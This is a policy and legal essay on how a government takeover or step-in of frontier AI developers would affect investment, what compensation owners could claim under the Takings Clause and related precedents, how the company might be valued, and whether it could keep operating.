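Even a friendly government may regret its terms after an investment succeeds. The Trump administration took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. According to Mike Dolan, a columnist for Reuters, the stake's value rose from $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year, and Trump said he "should have asked for more".

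A developer's spending on a training run is as hard to recover as the cost of digging a mine. But a data center can serve other customers, researchers can resign, and competitors may overtake a leading model within months. A government that seizes a model therefore gets an asset that loses value quickly, and someone has to pay for its replacement. That gives AI investors more bargaining power than the mining companies Vernon described.

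### When a government keeps its promise

*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1994), by Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall, models when a government would honor an agreement with a foreign investor. In the model, the company invests in each period, and the government can either take its agreed share of the output or seize all of it. No court can enforce the agreement, but if the government seizes the output, the company never invests there again.

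The government keeps its promise if its share today, plus the present value of its future shares, is worth at least as much as everything it could seize today. Suppose it could seize $30 billion now or collect $4 billion in taxes every year, starting now. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the taxes are worth $44 billion, so it keeps its promise. At 20 percent, they are worth only $24 billion, so it seizes the output. A government that expects to lose the next election may discount the future more heavily.

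Under the best agreement that both the investor and the government would keep, investment starts low and grows, and the government gets most of its share later. This gives the government more to lose by breaking the agreement. A public stake in an AI developer could have a similar effect.

Governments are most tempted to seize a company when its output is unusually valuable. This is worrying for AI because a capability trigger takes effect once a developer has succeeded. If officials believed that one model would decide the competition with China, they might care very little about discouraging investment in the next one. They might also take over a developer to prevent an attack rather than to make money, and then the fear of losing future taxes would do little to restrain them.

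### A worked example

Suppose that investors can put $10 billion into a model with a 25 percent chance of being worth $60 billion and a 75 percent chance of being worth nothing. Without any risk of takeover, the expected return is $15 billion. Now suppose that the state takes over half of all successful projects, and pays the owners an amount C. In billions of dollars, the expected return is:

0.25 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × C) = 7.5 + C/8

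| Owners receive after a takeover | Expected return | Expected profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $7.5 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| Cost plus 10 percent ($11 billion) | $8.9 billion | −$1.1 billion |
| One third of value ($20 billion) | $10 billion | None |
| Two thirds of value ($40 billion) | $12.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Full value ($60 billion) | $15 billion | $5 billion |

If the state takes a successful model and repays investors only their cost plus 10 percent, they lose money overall because the payment doesn't cover their failed projects. Eight such projects cost $80 billion in total, and on average two succeed, one of which the state takes. The investors receive $60 billion from the one they keep and $11 billion for the other, which is $9 billion less than they spent. To break even, they would need $20 billion for the model the state takes, or a third of its value.

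Investors who have to wait years for their money need to do better than break even. If they need an expected return of $12 billion, compensation has to reach $36 billion, or 60 percent of value.

The likelihood of a takeover matters as much as the compensation. With compensation of cost plus 10 percent, the project breaks even if the state takes about 41 percent of successes instead of half. With no compensation, it breaks even if the state takes one success in three.

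A temporary step-in would deter investors less than a permanent seizure would. If it cost the owners a quarter of the model's value and then ended, the expected return would be $13.1 billion without compensation. But investors would have to believe that the state would hand the company back.

### Evidence from infrastructure and oil

José Luis Guasch, an economist at the World Bank, studied more than 1,000 infrastructure contracts that Latin American and Caribbean governments awarded between 1985 and 2000. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), he found that the parties renegotiated 30 percent of them, after an average of 2.2 years. The share was 55 percent in transport and 74 percent in water.

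Companies initiated 61 percent of the renegotiations, governments initiated 26 percent, and the two sides jointly initiated the rest. About six in ten renegotiations led to higher prices for users. Companies could bid low to win a contract, then ask for better terms once the government depended on them. An AI developer that runs essential public services could do the same.

The renegotiation rate was 17 percent where a regulator already existed when the government awarded the contract, compared with 61 percent where one didn't. Countries with regulators may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the regulators lowered the rate. The study also covers only signed contracts, so it leaves out investors who decided not to invest.

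In *Institutions and the Location of Oil Exploration* (2020), James Cust and Torfinn Harding compared oil drilling on either side of national borders, where the geology is similar but the governments differ. They found about twice as much exploration on the side with better political institutions. This is fairly strong evidence that investors care how a government treats them, although expropriation is only one of the risks that better institutions reduce.

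In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin use data from 1960 to 2006 and find that governments were more likely to nationalize oil companies' assets when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. This fits Thomas and Worrall's model, in which the government's temptation to seize assets grows with the value of the output.

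A capability trigger in the United States would not expose investors to all the risks of drilling in a country with weak courts, so the oil studies are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Oil companies can also often drill in a neighboring country instead, while investors who want to fund a frontier developer have only a few to choose from.

### What AI companies tell investors

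Anthropic's share prospectus, made public on October 26, 2026, describes the risk of government action. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company may suffer "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the president's February order to stop federal agencies using its models and the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic also discloses the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026).

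*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warns of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety. An incident at another company could hurt Anthropic's investors too. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses".

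Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's prospectus covers a takeover. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, lists "possible nationalization" among the risks that stood out. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the company may have left out the risk that the government would seize control.

Porcaro's scenario should especially worry outside investors. After the listing, two special shares will effectively control Anthropic. One lets a trust appoint most of the board, and the other gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither carries a claim on the company's profits, so the state could try to seize only those two shares and pay ordinary shareholders nothing, since they would keep their stock. They would still own nearly all of the company's economic value, so their losses would depend on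 how the state ran the company. Porcaro expects lawsuits and thinks a court might be skeptical of the tactic.

These warnings are better evidence of what Anthropic's lawyers worry about than of what investors expect. Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose long lists of risks when they go public (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A company has good reason to mention even an unlikely risk, since investors may sue over one it left out.

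OpenAI gave prospective investors a similar document during its funding round in early 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a 'risk factor' in its business*, CNBC's account of the document covers dependence on Microsoft, chip shortages, a possible conflict affecting Taiwan's chip industry, and lawsuits. The account doesn't mention a state takeover, but a news summary could easily omit that risk.

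### How investors reacted in 2026

No available evidence isolates the effect of the June export order on investment in AI. Two days before the order, the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion. In November, according to Porcaro, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, about 45 percent more.

The order clearly didn't deter every investor, but the value might have risen further without it. Anthropic was also growing very fast, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The $1.4 trillion figure was a target that investors had not yet paid.

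Economists would normally measure the effect with an event study, which compares a company's share price around the date of some news with the prices of similar companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in June. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, was due to list on June 12, the day of the order, so it had no earlier market price for comparison. Amazon's shares were already trading, but its stake in Anthropic was only a small part of its value. Once Anthropic's shares trade, a similar order would give economists much better data.

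In *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), cloud computing analyst David Linthicum said investors should have expected the government to intervene. He also predicted a "chilling effect" on research, because a developer might hesitate to release a model if an order could cost it billions in revenue. That is plausible, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 less than a month after the order.

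Anthropic's reserves could also delay any visible effect. It had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could have kept operating for some time without new investors.

Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its cash. The blogger thezvi puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and cites a Wall Street Journal report that most of its cloud agreements can't be canceled. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once the full capacity is available. At that rate, it would owe about $4.6 billion for the 45 days that a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last, even if the order took its main product off the market. Investors therefore have to worry about bills the company can't stop paying as well as money it has already spent.

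The evidence on state shareholdings is no clearer. Intel's share price soared while the government held a 10 percent stake, but demand for chips could explain the rise. Dolan notes that some investors may see a stake as a sign that the government would not let a company fail, while others may fear political interference. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public on June 8, three days after Trump endorsed the idea of taking stakes in AI companies. It must have started preparing long before, so the filing shows only that his remarks didn't stop it. A minority stake would also leave managers in charge, so even a clear market reaction to one would reveal little about how much investors fear a takeover.

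### Would less investment be a bad thing?

If a trigger discourages investment in safe and useful models, the public loses medicines, software and other products those models might have helped create. Developers may also have less money for security and safety research, which a company short of cash may well cut before the work that brings in customers.

But some AI investment may be wasteful even when it is profitable. Suppose only one lab can win a market worth $60 billion, each contender spends $10 billion, and all have the same chance of winning. Entering is worthwhile as long as no more than six labs compete. Six labs would together spend $60 billion, the whole value of the market.

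If the labs face the takeover risk from the earlier example, with compensation of a third of value, the winner has an even chance of getting $60 billion or $20 billion. The prize is then worth $40 billion on average, so only four labs enter. The public gets the same model, and the labs spend $20 billion less in total.

This argument fails if the labs are trying different things. If each has an independent 25 percent chance of a breakthrough, going from six labs to four lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 82 to 68 percent. That is a loss if the breakthrough is a cancer drug, but it may not be if the breakthrough is a model that can break into power grids.

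Racing between developers also affects how careful they are. According to thezvi, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets its models to help build their successors. Making success less profitable would reduce that pressure a little, but would not by itself make any developer safer.

A trigger based on missing safeguards should do more, because investors would then have a reason to pay for safeguards.

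### Clear rules or an undefined threat

Investors already face some risk of state intervention, so a takeover law should be compared with that existing risk. Suppose the government would take over one in 20 AI projects, but nobody knows how it would choose. All 20 developers have to plan for a takeover, even one that makes software for dentists. If a law limits takeovers to models with a specific dangerous capability, most of the 20 can ignore the risk, and the rest know what they would have to change to avoid a takeover.

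A fund that owns shares in all 20 developers gains if the rule leads them to fix problems that would have led to takeovers, but not if the number of takeovers stays the same. After the June controls ended, Anthropic said it hoped for "systematic rules for the whole industry" (Fortune, 2026).

Research on other industries supports the idea that uncertainty deters investment. Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built an index of policy uncertainty from newspaper articles for *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016). When the index rose, companies that depended more on government spending reduced their investment more than others did. The index covers many kinds of policy, so it can't show how investors would react to a takeover rule.

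A clear trigger could also increase the risk to investors. At present, a court might stop a takeover that Congress had not authorized, as the Supreme Court did in the steel case. A statute would remove much of that protection, so some investors may prefer the present uncertainty. The law is more likely to reassure them if it stops officials from using other powers to take over the company and sets out how the owners get it back.

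### Where the money would go instead

Some investors who avoid frontier models may instead fund models just below the trigger. A $10 billion project with a 25 percent chance of producing a model worth $50 billion, with no risk of takeover, has an expected return of $12.5 billion. The more capable model in the earlier example has an expected return of $10 billion if compensation is a third of value. Investors would therefore choose the weaker model, even though the stronger one has an expected value of $15 billion before any takeover. This choice wastes $2.5 billion of expected value if the stronger model is safe, but if it is dangerous, discouraging investment in it may be the purpose of the rule.

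Other investors might choose data centers, which keep much of their value whoever rents them, or developers in countries without a trigger. Moving investment to those countries would be especially unhelpful if they also had weaker safety rules. But the obstacles to moving a developer abroad would also limit this shift.

Fear of a takeover could also make investors impatient. In *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (2000), Henning Bohn and Robert Deacon found that countries where owners were more likely to lose their property drilled less for oil but cut down forests faster. Drilling needs a lot of money up front, whereas an owner who fears losing a forest can sell the timber now.

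Investors who expected a state takeover might refuse to fund research that would take three years to pay off, and might press the developer to sell its existing model as widely and quickly as possible. They might also ask for early dividends or make short-term loans instead of buying shares. Safety research would be vulnerable because it often takes years and brings in little revenue. A law could partly offset this by counting a developer's spending on safeguards in full toward compensation, even if the state still has to step in.

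## What compensation would the owners be due?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution ends with the Takings Clause: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." The clause lets the government take property as long as it pays. Owners usually sue for the money afterward, so a law authorizing a seizure can lead to large payments even if it never mentions compensation. Owners are in a weaker position if no law authorized the seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), a case about the seizure of steel mills, the Supreme Court noted doubt about whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure.

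What a frontier developer's owners could claim depends on what the state does.

| Act | Likely test | Closest precedent | Owners' prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a halt | Three factors from *Penn Central* | Gold mines closed in 1942 | Poor, at least for a short halt |
| Running the company for a time | A taking, with payment for its use | *Kimball Laundry* and *Pewee Coal* | Good, unless the owners accepted the power beforehand |
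| Copying the weights | Unsettled | *Monsanto* | Depend on what the state does with the copy |
| Taking shares | Automatic taking | *Horne* | Very good, unless the company agreed |

### Ordering a halt

The general test for whether a regulation requires compensation comes from the Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978). Courts consider how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested, and whether the government's action looks more like a seizure or ordinary regulation. In *Penn Central*, New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build a 50-story office tower on top of it. The city won, partly because the owner could still use the terminal as it always had.

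A wartime case is closer to a halt in AI. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would move to copper mines. The order lasted until June 1945. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the owners were due nothing, because the government had not occupied or used the mines and the order was a reasonable wartime regulation. Under that precedent, Anthropic would have had little chance of compensation for the 18 days in June 2026 when it could not sell Fable 5.

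A permanent ban might be different. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that removes all the economic value of a piece of land is usually a taking. But in the same opinion, the Court warned owners of other property that new regulation might make it worthless. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) describes a case about tobacco formulas in which two appeals judges disagreed about whether the *Lucas* rule applies to anything except land.

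### Running the company for a time

In November 1942 the Army took over a family laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the three brothers who owned the company stayed on as manager. The laundry could not serve its regular customers until March 1946. A jury awarded the family $70,000 a year in rent and about $46,000 for damage to the machinery, but nothing for the lost customers.

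In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court approved the rent but held that the government also had to pay for temporarily depriving the family of the laundry's "going-concern value", the extra earning power from good management and loyal customers. The family had to prove that a buyer would have paid for that value. Four of the nine justices dissented because the Army had never used the customer list.

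The ruling covers what the customers would have contributed during the occupation, but apparently not the business the owner never wins back. An AI developer that loses its customers to a competitor during a six-month step-in might suffer most of its losses after the state has left.

*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) concerned a takeover that changed much less. In 1943 the government seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. Mine officials had to run them as government agents and fly the American flag. Pewee lost $36,128.96 during the five and a half months of government control, and a lower court awarded it $2,241.26, mostly for a wage increase that the government had ordered. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that there had been a taking, but only five supported the award, and they disagreed about why. Four thought that when the government runs a business,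 it must normally bear all the losses. Justice Stanley Reed, the fifth, would have made it pay only for losses that its decisions had caused.

This disagreement could involve large sums if the developer is still losing money. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company normally loses $1 billion a month but loses $1.3 billion a month during a six-month step-in. The government would owe $7.8 billion for operating losses under the first view and $1.8 billion under Reed's.

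### Copying the weights

Copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because a mathematical process, rather than a human author, produces them. Musser explains that trade secret law is often the only protection. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that a trade secret, which is valuable information that a company keeps confidential, can count as property under the Takings Clause.

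If officials only store a copy of the weights securely, the owner loses very little unless someone steals it. If an agency runs the copy instead of paying for access, the developer loses a customer. If the government gives the weights to a competitor or publishes them, they are no longer secret. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Monsanto* that a trade secret's value lies in keeping others from using it, so an owner can lose its property while still having the information. That reasoning would support a claim for compensation if the government published the weights, and probably also if it used them.

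A developer can go on using weights that the state has copied, unlike the owner of a seized truck, who can no longer drive it. A developer might still argue that any copying is automatically a taking, as the physical seizure of goods is. No court has decided the question for a frontier model.

### Taking shares

Federal rules once required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop so that the government could support the price. A lower court ruled for the government, partly because the growers kept an interest in any profit from the raisins. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), holding that physically seizing personal property is a taking even if the owner keeps such an interest.

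A similar argument applies to confiscating shares, though they are less tangible than raisins. On The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the law professor Ilya Somin argued that Senator Sanders's plan to take half of AI companies' stock would violate the Takings Clause. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, agrees and adds that calling the transfer a tax does not solve the constitutional problem.

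A company can also hand over shares under pressure. Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* argues that a stake the government obtains through threats is a taking too. Shareholders have difficulty making that claim because their company's board has usually agreed to the deal.

Starr International, a large shareholder in the insurer AIG, won no compensation in *Starr v. United States*. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion and demanded almost 80 percent of the company in return. In 2015 a trial judge ruled that the Fed had no legal authority to demand the shares, but awarded Starr nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. Two years later an appeals court held that any claim belonged to AIG, which had declined to sue. A frontier developer's shareholders could also be unable to sue if its board gave the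 state new shares to avoid something worse. They would have a stronger argument for damages, though, because a successful developer does not need a rescue.

### What the owners could foresee

Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get permission to sell its pesticides. The data had cost the company more than $23.6 million. Monsanto sued because the agency could use the data when considering competitors' products and publish some of it.

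The outcome depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After that, the law specified how the agency could use and disclose the data. A company that submitted data on those terms in exchange for permission to sell could not claim a taking when the agency followed them.

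Monsanto also lost on data from before October 1972, when the law did not address the issue. The majority thought that a company in such a heavily regulated industry should have realized that the government might decide to disclose the data. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on this point, objecting that the majority relied on only "some evidence" that companies knew how officials used the data.

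Bank owners have done even worse. Saratoga, a California savings and loan association, obtained federal deposit insurance knowing that regulators could take it over for unsafe practices. Regulators did so in 1989 and later sold most of it. The Federal Circuit awarded the owner nothing in *California Housing Securities, Inc. v. United States* (1992), reasoning that Saratoga had never had a right to keep the government out in those circumstances. The court distinguished *Pewee Coal* because the wartime rules had "appeared suddenly", after the company had gone into mining.

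The Federal Circuit's *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994) extended this reasoning to the value of shares. Regulators had closed a New York bank in 1985, after rumors of their investigation started a run. Its owners argued that they were suing for their lost investment, not the bank's offices. The judges held that this made no difference, because anyone who invests in a bank should expect regulators to enforce banking law. The Justice Department's brief in a later case, *Franklin Savings Corporation v. United States*, reports that the owners of another savings association lost a similar claim.

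### Would an AI trigger count as fair warning?

A step-in law would warn investors that the state could take over a developer. In the bank cases, the government's position was also helped by banks' decades under federal supervision and the deposit insurance they received in return. AI developers have no comparable history of supervision, and a law that only authorized a takeover would offer them no benefit in exchange.

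In *Horne*, the government argued that growers accepted the raisin rules by choosing to sell raisins. The justices replied that selling produce is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property. They distinguished *Monsanto* because pesticides are dangerous and raisins are a healthy snack. A model that has crossed a capability threshold is much easier to compare to a pesticide, which helps the government. But a court might not accept that every model the developer owns is equally dangerous.

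In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court held that buying land after a restriction takes effect does not automatically rule out a claim for compensation. Congress therefore can't rule out such claims just by announcing its plans early.

The government would be in a stronger position if it attached the step-in right to a license. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that licensing for AI models could follow the rules for aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants. A developer would accept a step-in on stated conditions in return for permission to release a model above the threshold. Musser warns that some scholars see this kind of exchange as an unconstitutional condition, arguing that a company should not have to give up property rights to get a license. The condition would be easier to defend if it allowed a step-in only when safeguards failed and only for as long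 as necessary.

The question is harder for developers that existed before the law. The judges in *California Housing* accepted that later amendments can bind companies in a regulated industry, but those amendments had changed procedure more than substance. A new power to take over companies that had faced very little federal regulation looks more like the sudden seizure of the coal mines.

OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly claim that regulation took them completely by surprise, since both have asked for it and Anthropic warns investors about it in its prospectus. But an investor can expect regulation, or even a takeover, and still expect the government to pay compensation.

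The problem would shrink over time because developers replace their best models every few months. Within a few years, most of the valuable weights would come from training runs that began after the law took effect. Older data centers and customer relationships would last longer. Congress could also offer existing developers something in return for accepting the terms, such as a cap on their liability for accidents or access to federal land and electricity. That would be closer to the bargain banks made for deposit insurance.

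### Europe and investment treaties

European human rights law also protects property but gives governments more freedom over how much to pay for it. In 1977 Britain nationalized its main aircraft and shipbuilding companies. It paid what their shares would have been worth on average between September 1973 and the general election of February 1974, after which Labour took office with a promise to nationalize them. By 1977 some of the companies had grown a good deal, and inflation had been high. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the payments. It held that compensation must be reasonably related to the property's value, but that a public purpose such as economic reform may justify paying less than the full market price.

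Shareholders in the bank Northern Rock got nothing. Britain had supported the bank with emergency loans after a run in 2007, and nationalized it in February 2008. By law, an independent valuer had to assume that the state had withdrawn its support and would give no more, and he valued the shares at zero. SRM Global, a hedge fund, argued that these assumptions made the result inevitable. The English Court of Appeal rejected its claim in 2009, and the European Court rejected the shareholders' case in 2012. Both courts accepted that the state need not pay owners for value that its support had created.

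An AI law could similarly require the valuer to assume, for example, that nobody could lawfully sell the model without safeguards. The Northern Rock rulings give such a rule only limited support, because the bank was failing, whereas the developer might be highly profitable.

Foreign shareholders may also be able to bring a claim under an investment treaty. Many of these treaties let investors take a government to international arbitration and require the government to pay full market value for property it expropriates. The tribunal applies the treaty instead of the Takings Clause, so a US ruling on advance notice would not settle the case. Singapore, whose sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic, has a trade agreement with the United States that includes these protections. Japan, where the OpenAI investor SoftBank is based, has no such agreement. Newer US treaties generally protect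 nondiscriminatory safety regulation and measures for essential security, so a claim would be difficult if the government had acted in a genuine emergency.

### Putting a price on the company

Suppose a developer has spent $40 billion, had $20 billion in revenue last year, and has shares worth $200 billion. Older models and data centers account for $50 billion of the share value, and a new model that regulators consider dangerous accounts for the other $150 billion. (These figures are invented.) The state now takes over the company permanently.

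| Method | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Market price before anyone expected a takeover | All the shares at that price | $200 billion |
| Independent appraisal | $50 billion, plus $150 billion × a 60 percent chance that regulators would have allowed sales | $140 billion |
| Formula fixed in advance | Five times last year's revenue | $100 billion |
| Auction | Best offer from a bidder who expects many researchers to leave | $90 billion |
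| Cost plus 10 percent | $40 billion × 1.1 | $44 billion |

There is a reasonable argument for every method, but the highest payment is more than four times the lowest. American courts normally use the market price at the time of the taking. For property that is seldom sold, *Kimball Laundry* accepts other evidence and describes the result as "a guess, as well informed as possible".

Cost is easy to check against invoices, but it leaves out both the company's success and the failures that investors paid for. A formula is quick and predictable, but managers can manipulate it. If the state pays a multiple of revenue, for instance, they might sell access below cost to increase revenue. Congress also can't make the formula final, because the Supreme Court held in 1893 that judges decide what compensation is just. A formula would work better as a first offer, or as a term the developer had accepted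 in a contract.

With an independent appraisal, the parties would mostly dispute the appraiser's instructions. Raising the assumed chance of approval from 60 to 80 percent, for example, would add $30 billion to the payment. Musser recommends letting companies take compensation claims to arbitration first, as the pesticide law did, because courts would then be less likely to strike down the whole law or second-guess the amount.

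The economist Michael Kremer proposed an auction for a different purpose in *Patent Buyouts* (1998). The government would invite bids for a patent, use them to estimate its value, and usually buy the patent itself so anyone could use the invention. In a small, randomly chosen share of cases, the highest bidder would get the patent, which would give bidders a reason to bid seriously.

That random sale is a serious problem if the model is dangerous, because the state would occasionally have to sell the model it was trying to contain. It could sell a claim on the company's profits instead, but bidders would then be pricing a company under state control. The best-informed bidders for a frontier model are also its developer's competitors, who could learn its secrets by inspecting it. Kremer proposes paying inventors more than the winning bid because society gains more from a patent than its owner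 does. Under *Kimball Laundry*, just compensation depends on the owner's loss and not on the government's gain, so it could not include that kind of premium.

The researchers are hard to value under any method. The blogger jhallard points out in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that researchers in California can switch labs at will. The owners would want payment for the team that made the company successful, but the state could reply that it had not taken the team and that half the researchers might leave next week.

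A temporary step-in should cost much less. If investors expect a return of 10 percent a year from a company like this, six months' rent would be about $10 billion based on the market valuation, or $2.2 billion based on cost plus 10 percent, before any payment for damage.

### How the trigger changes the price

Setting compensation at the market price on the day before a takeover is also a problem because investors may already expect the takeover by then. The share price would then reflect both what a share would be worth if the company stayed private and what the state would pay for it.

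In the example, suppose that the law sets compensation at cost plus 10 percent and that investors see a 90 percent chance of a takeover. The company's market value falls to 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 44, or about $60 billion. If a judge then used $60 billion as the market price, that figure would reflect the expected takeover as well as the quality of the company.

Even a small discount can grow in this way. Suppose the law pays 80 percent of the last market value, P, and the chance of a takeover is p. In billions of dollars:

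P = (1 − p) × 200 + p × 0.8P

| Chance of a takeover | Market value just before | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $200 billion | – |
| 50 percent | $167 billion | $133 billion |
| 90 percent | $71 billion | $57 billion |

Investors know that the state will pay less than market value, so the market value falls, which lowers the payment and makes the market value fall again. If the law requires the state to pay 100 percent of market value, the value stays at $200 billion as long as a takeover might not happen. Once a takeover is certain, any price is possible, because the share price and the payment would then depend only on each other.

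The usual remedy is an earlier valuation date, as in *Lithgow*. American courts similarly try to ignore a public project's effect on the price of the land it needs. But a valuation goes out of date quickly when a developer grows as fast as Anthropic did in 2026. A law could start with the price before the first official finding, then adjust it for changes in the share prices of similar companies since then.

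Some of the fall in price may also be justified. If a test shows that a model helps people make weapons, investors should expect lawsuits and limits on its sale whether or not the state takes over. The valuer would have to deduct that loss but not the loss caused by fear of a takeover, although investors might learn of both risks from the same announcement.

### Must the state pay for a dangerous capability?

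In the example, $150 billion of the company's value depends on the state allowing sales of a model it considers dangerous. One answer is that the owners should get only the other $50 billion. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when Kansas banned alcohol. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), it held that the government could take a ranch without paying for the value added by permits to graze cattle on federal land, because it could have revoked the permits. Emergencies can reduce compensation further. The Army blew up oil depots in Manila in 1941 to keep them from the Japanese, and in 1952 the Court held that the owners were due nothing for the buildings. Officials who deleted weights to stop a theft in progress could make the same argument.

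The opposite answer is that the owners should get the full $200 billion. Training a powerful model is legal in the United States and requires no permit, so the model's value, unlike that of the rancher's grazing permits, is not a favor from the government. Most customers use such a model for ordinary work. Making a few shareholders pay for everyone's safety also seems unfair, particularly if the developer itself reported the danger.

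The compensation due may depend heavily on what the state does with the model after taking it. *The Meaning of "Taken for Public Use"*, a law review article, recommends that courts pay more attention to those words in the Takings Clause when deciding whether compensation is due. A government that locks the weights away is not using the model in any ordinary sense. But if it gives the model to its own hackers, it can hardly argue that the model's hacking ability has no lawful value.

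Dividing the value by use can combine the two answers. The state would pay nothing for sales it could have banned for every developer, but it would pay for lawful uses it had cut off and for any use it made of the model. If two thirds of the new model's value came from ordinary work that could continue safely, the owners in the example would receive $50 billion for the older business and $100 billion for the new model. The valuer would still have to estimate how much of that work customers would have bought from a model with stricter safeguards.

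## Could an AI developer keep running through a takeover?

Compensating the owners for their losses doesn't keep the company running. An AI developer depends on employees and suppliers who can leave or stop cooperating within days, and the state would control few of them when it stepped in.

| What must continue | Who controls it | What could break in the first days |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The employees themselves | Key people resign, or stay and do the minimum |
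| Weights and their security | A few engineers, and the cloud provider | Someone copies or deletes the weights while access rights are changing |
| Rented data centers | Cloud companies | The provider doesn't know whose instructions to follow, or a payment fails |
| Safety monitoring | Security and safety teams | Alerts go to managers who can no longer log in |
| Customer services | Operations engineers | A fault occurs and nobody has authority to fix it |
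| Unfinished training runs | Researchers | A run crashes, or continues with nobody watching it |

Monitoring is the easiest of these to overlook. Even with its usual staff in place, OpenAI took hours to stop the training run its monitors flagged in September 2026. A new administrator who didn't know whom to call could take much longer.

### Keeping services without new models

After a safety finding, the state may want to stop work on stronger models, including the next training run, but keep existing services running for users such as hospitals and businesses.

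Pausing a training run does less damage than shutting down many other industrial processes. Developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which they can resume. The main harms are idle computers and lost time against competitors.

Services still need some development work, because engineers have to repair security flaws and block new jailbreaks. A ban on all training would have ruled out the new classifier that brought Fable 5 back. A step-in order should therefore specify which frontier training it stops and allow work on small safety models. If customers already use the dangerous model, the administrator could move them to an older one.

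A government that steps in to stay ahead of China has a harder task because it also needs the research to continue, which depends much more on the staff.

### Knowledge that leaves with the staff

The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that the state can seize chips and data but not the judgment of the people who use them. Much of their knowledge is unwritten. Researchers choose the settings for a training run partly on instinct, and experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody understands. Results also depend on who works with whom. Meta hired top researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI, some for tens of millions of dollars, but hadn't regained a place among the leading American labs when jhallard wrote in early 2026.

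Employees can slow a company down without resigning. In jhallard's imagined takeover of Anthropic, people stop working late and write careful memos to protect themselves, so a job for the government takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Losing those researchers would be especially bad for a step-in meant to improve safety.

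The closest real test is OpenAI's board crisis. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board dismissed CEO Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had offered jobs to him and colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Within five days, OpenAI announced his return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

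The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the staff accept it. This supports jhallard's view that employees have a lot of leverage. But very few left, so the crisis doesn't show how well OpenAI could have worked without them. Microsoft's job offer also meant that employees risked little by threatening to leave, and many hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A government that kept the chief executive and protected employees' shares might face much less resistance.

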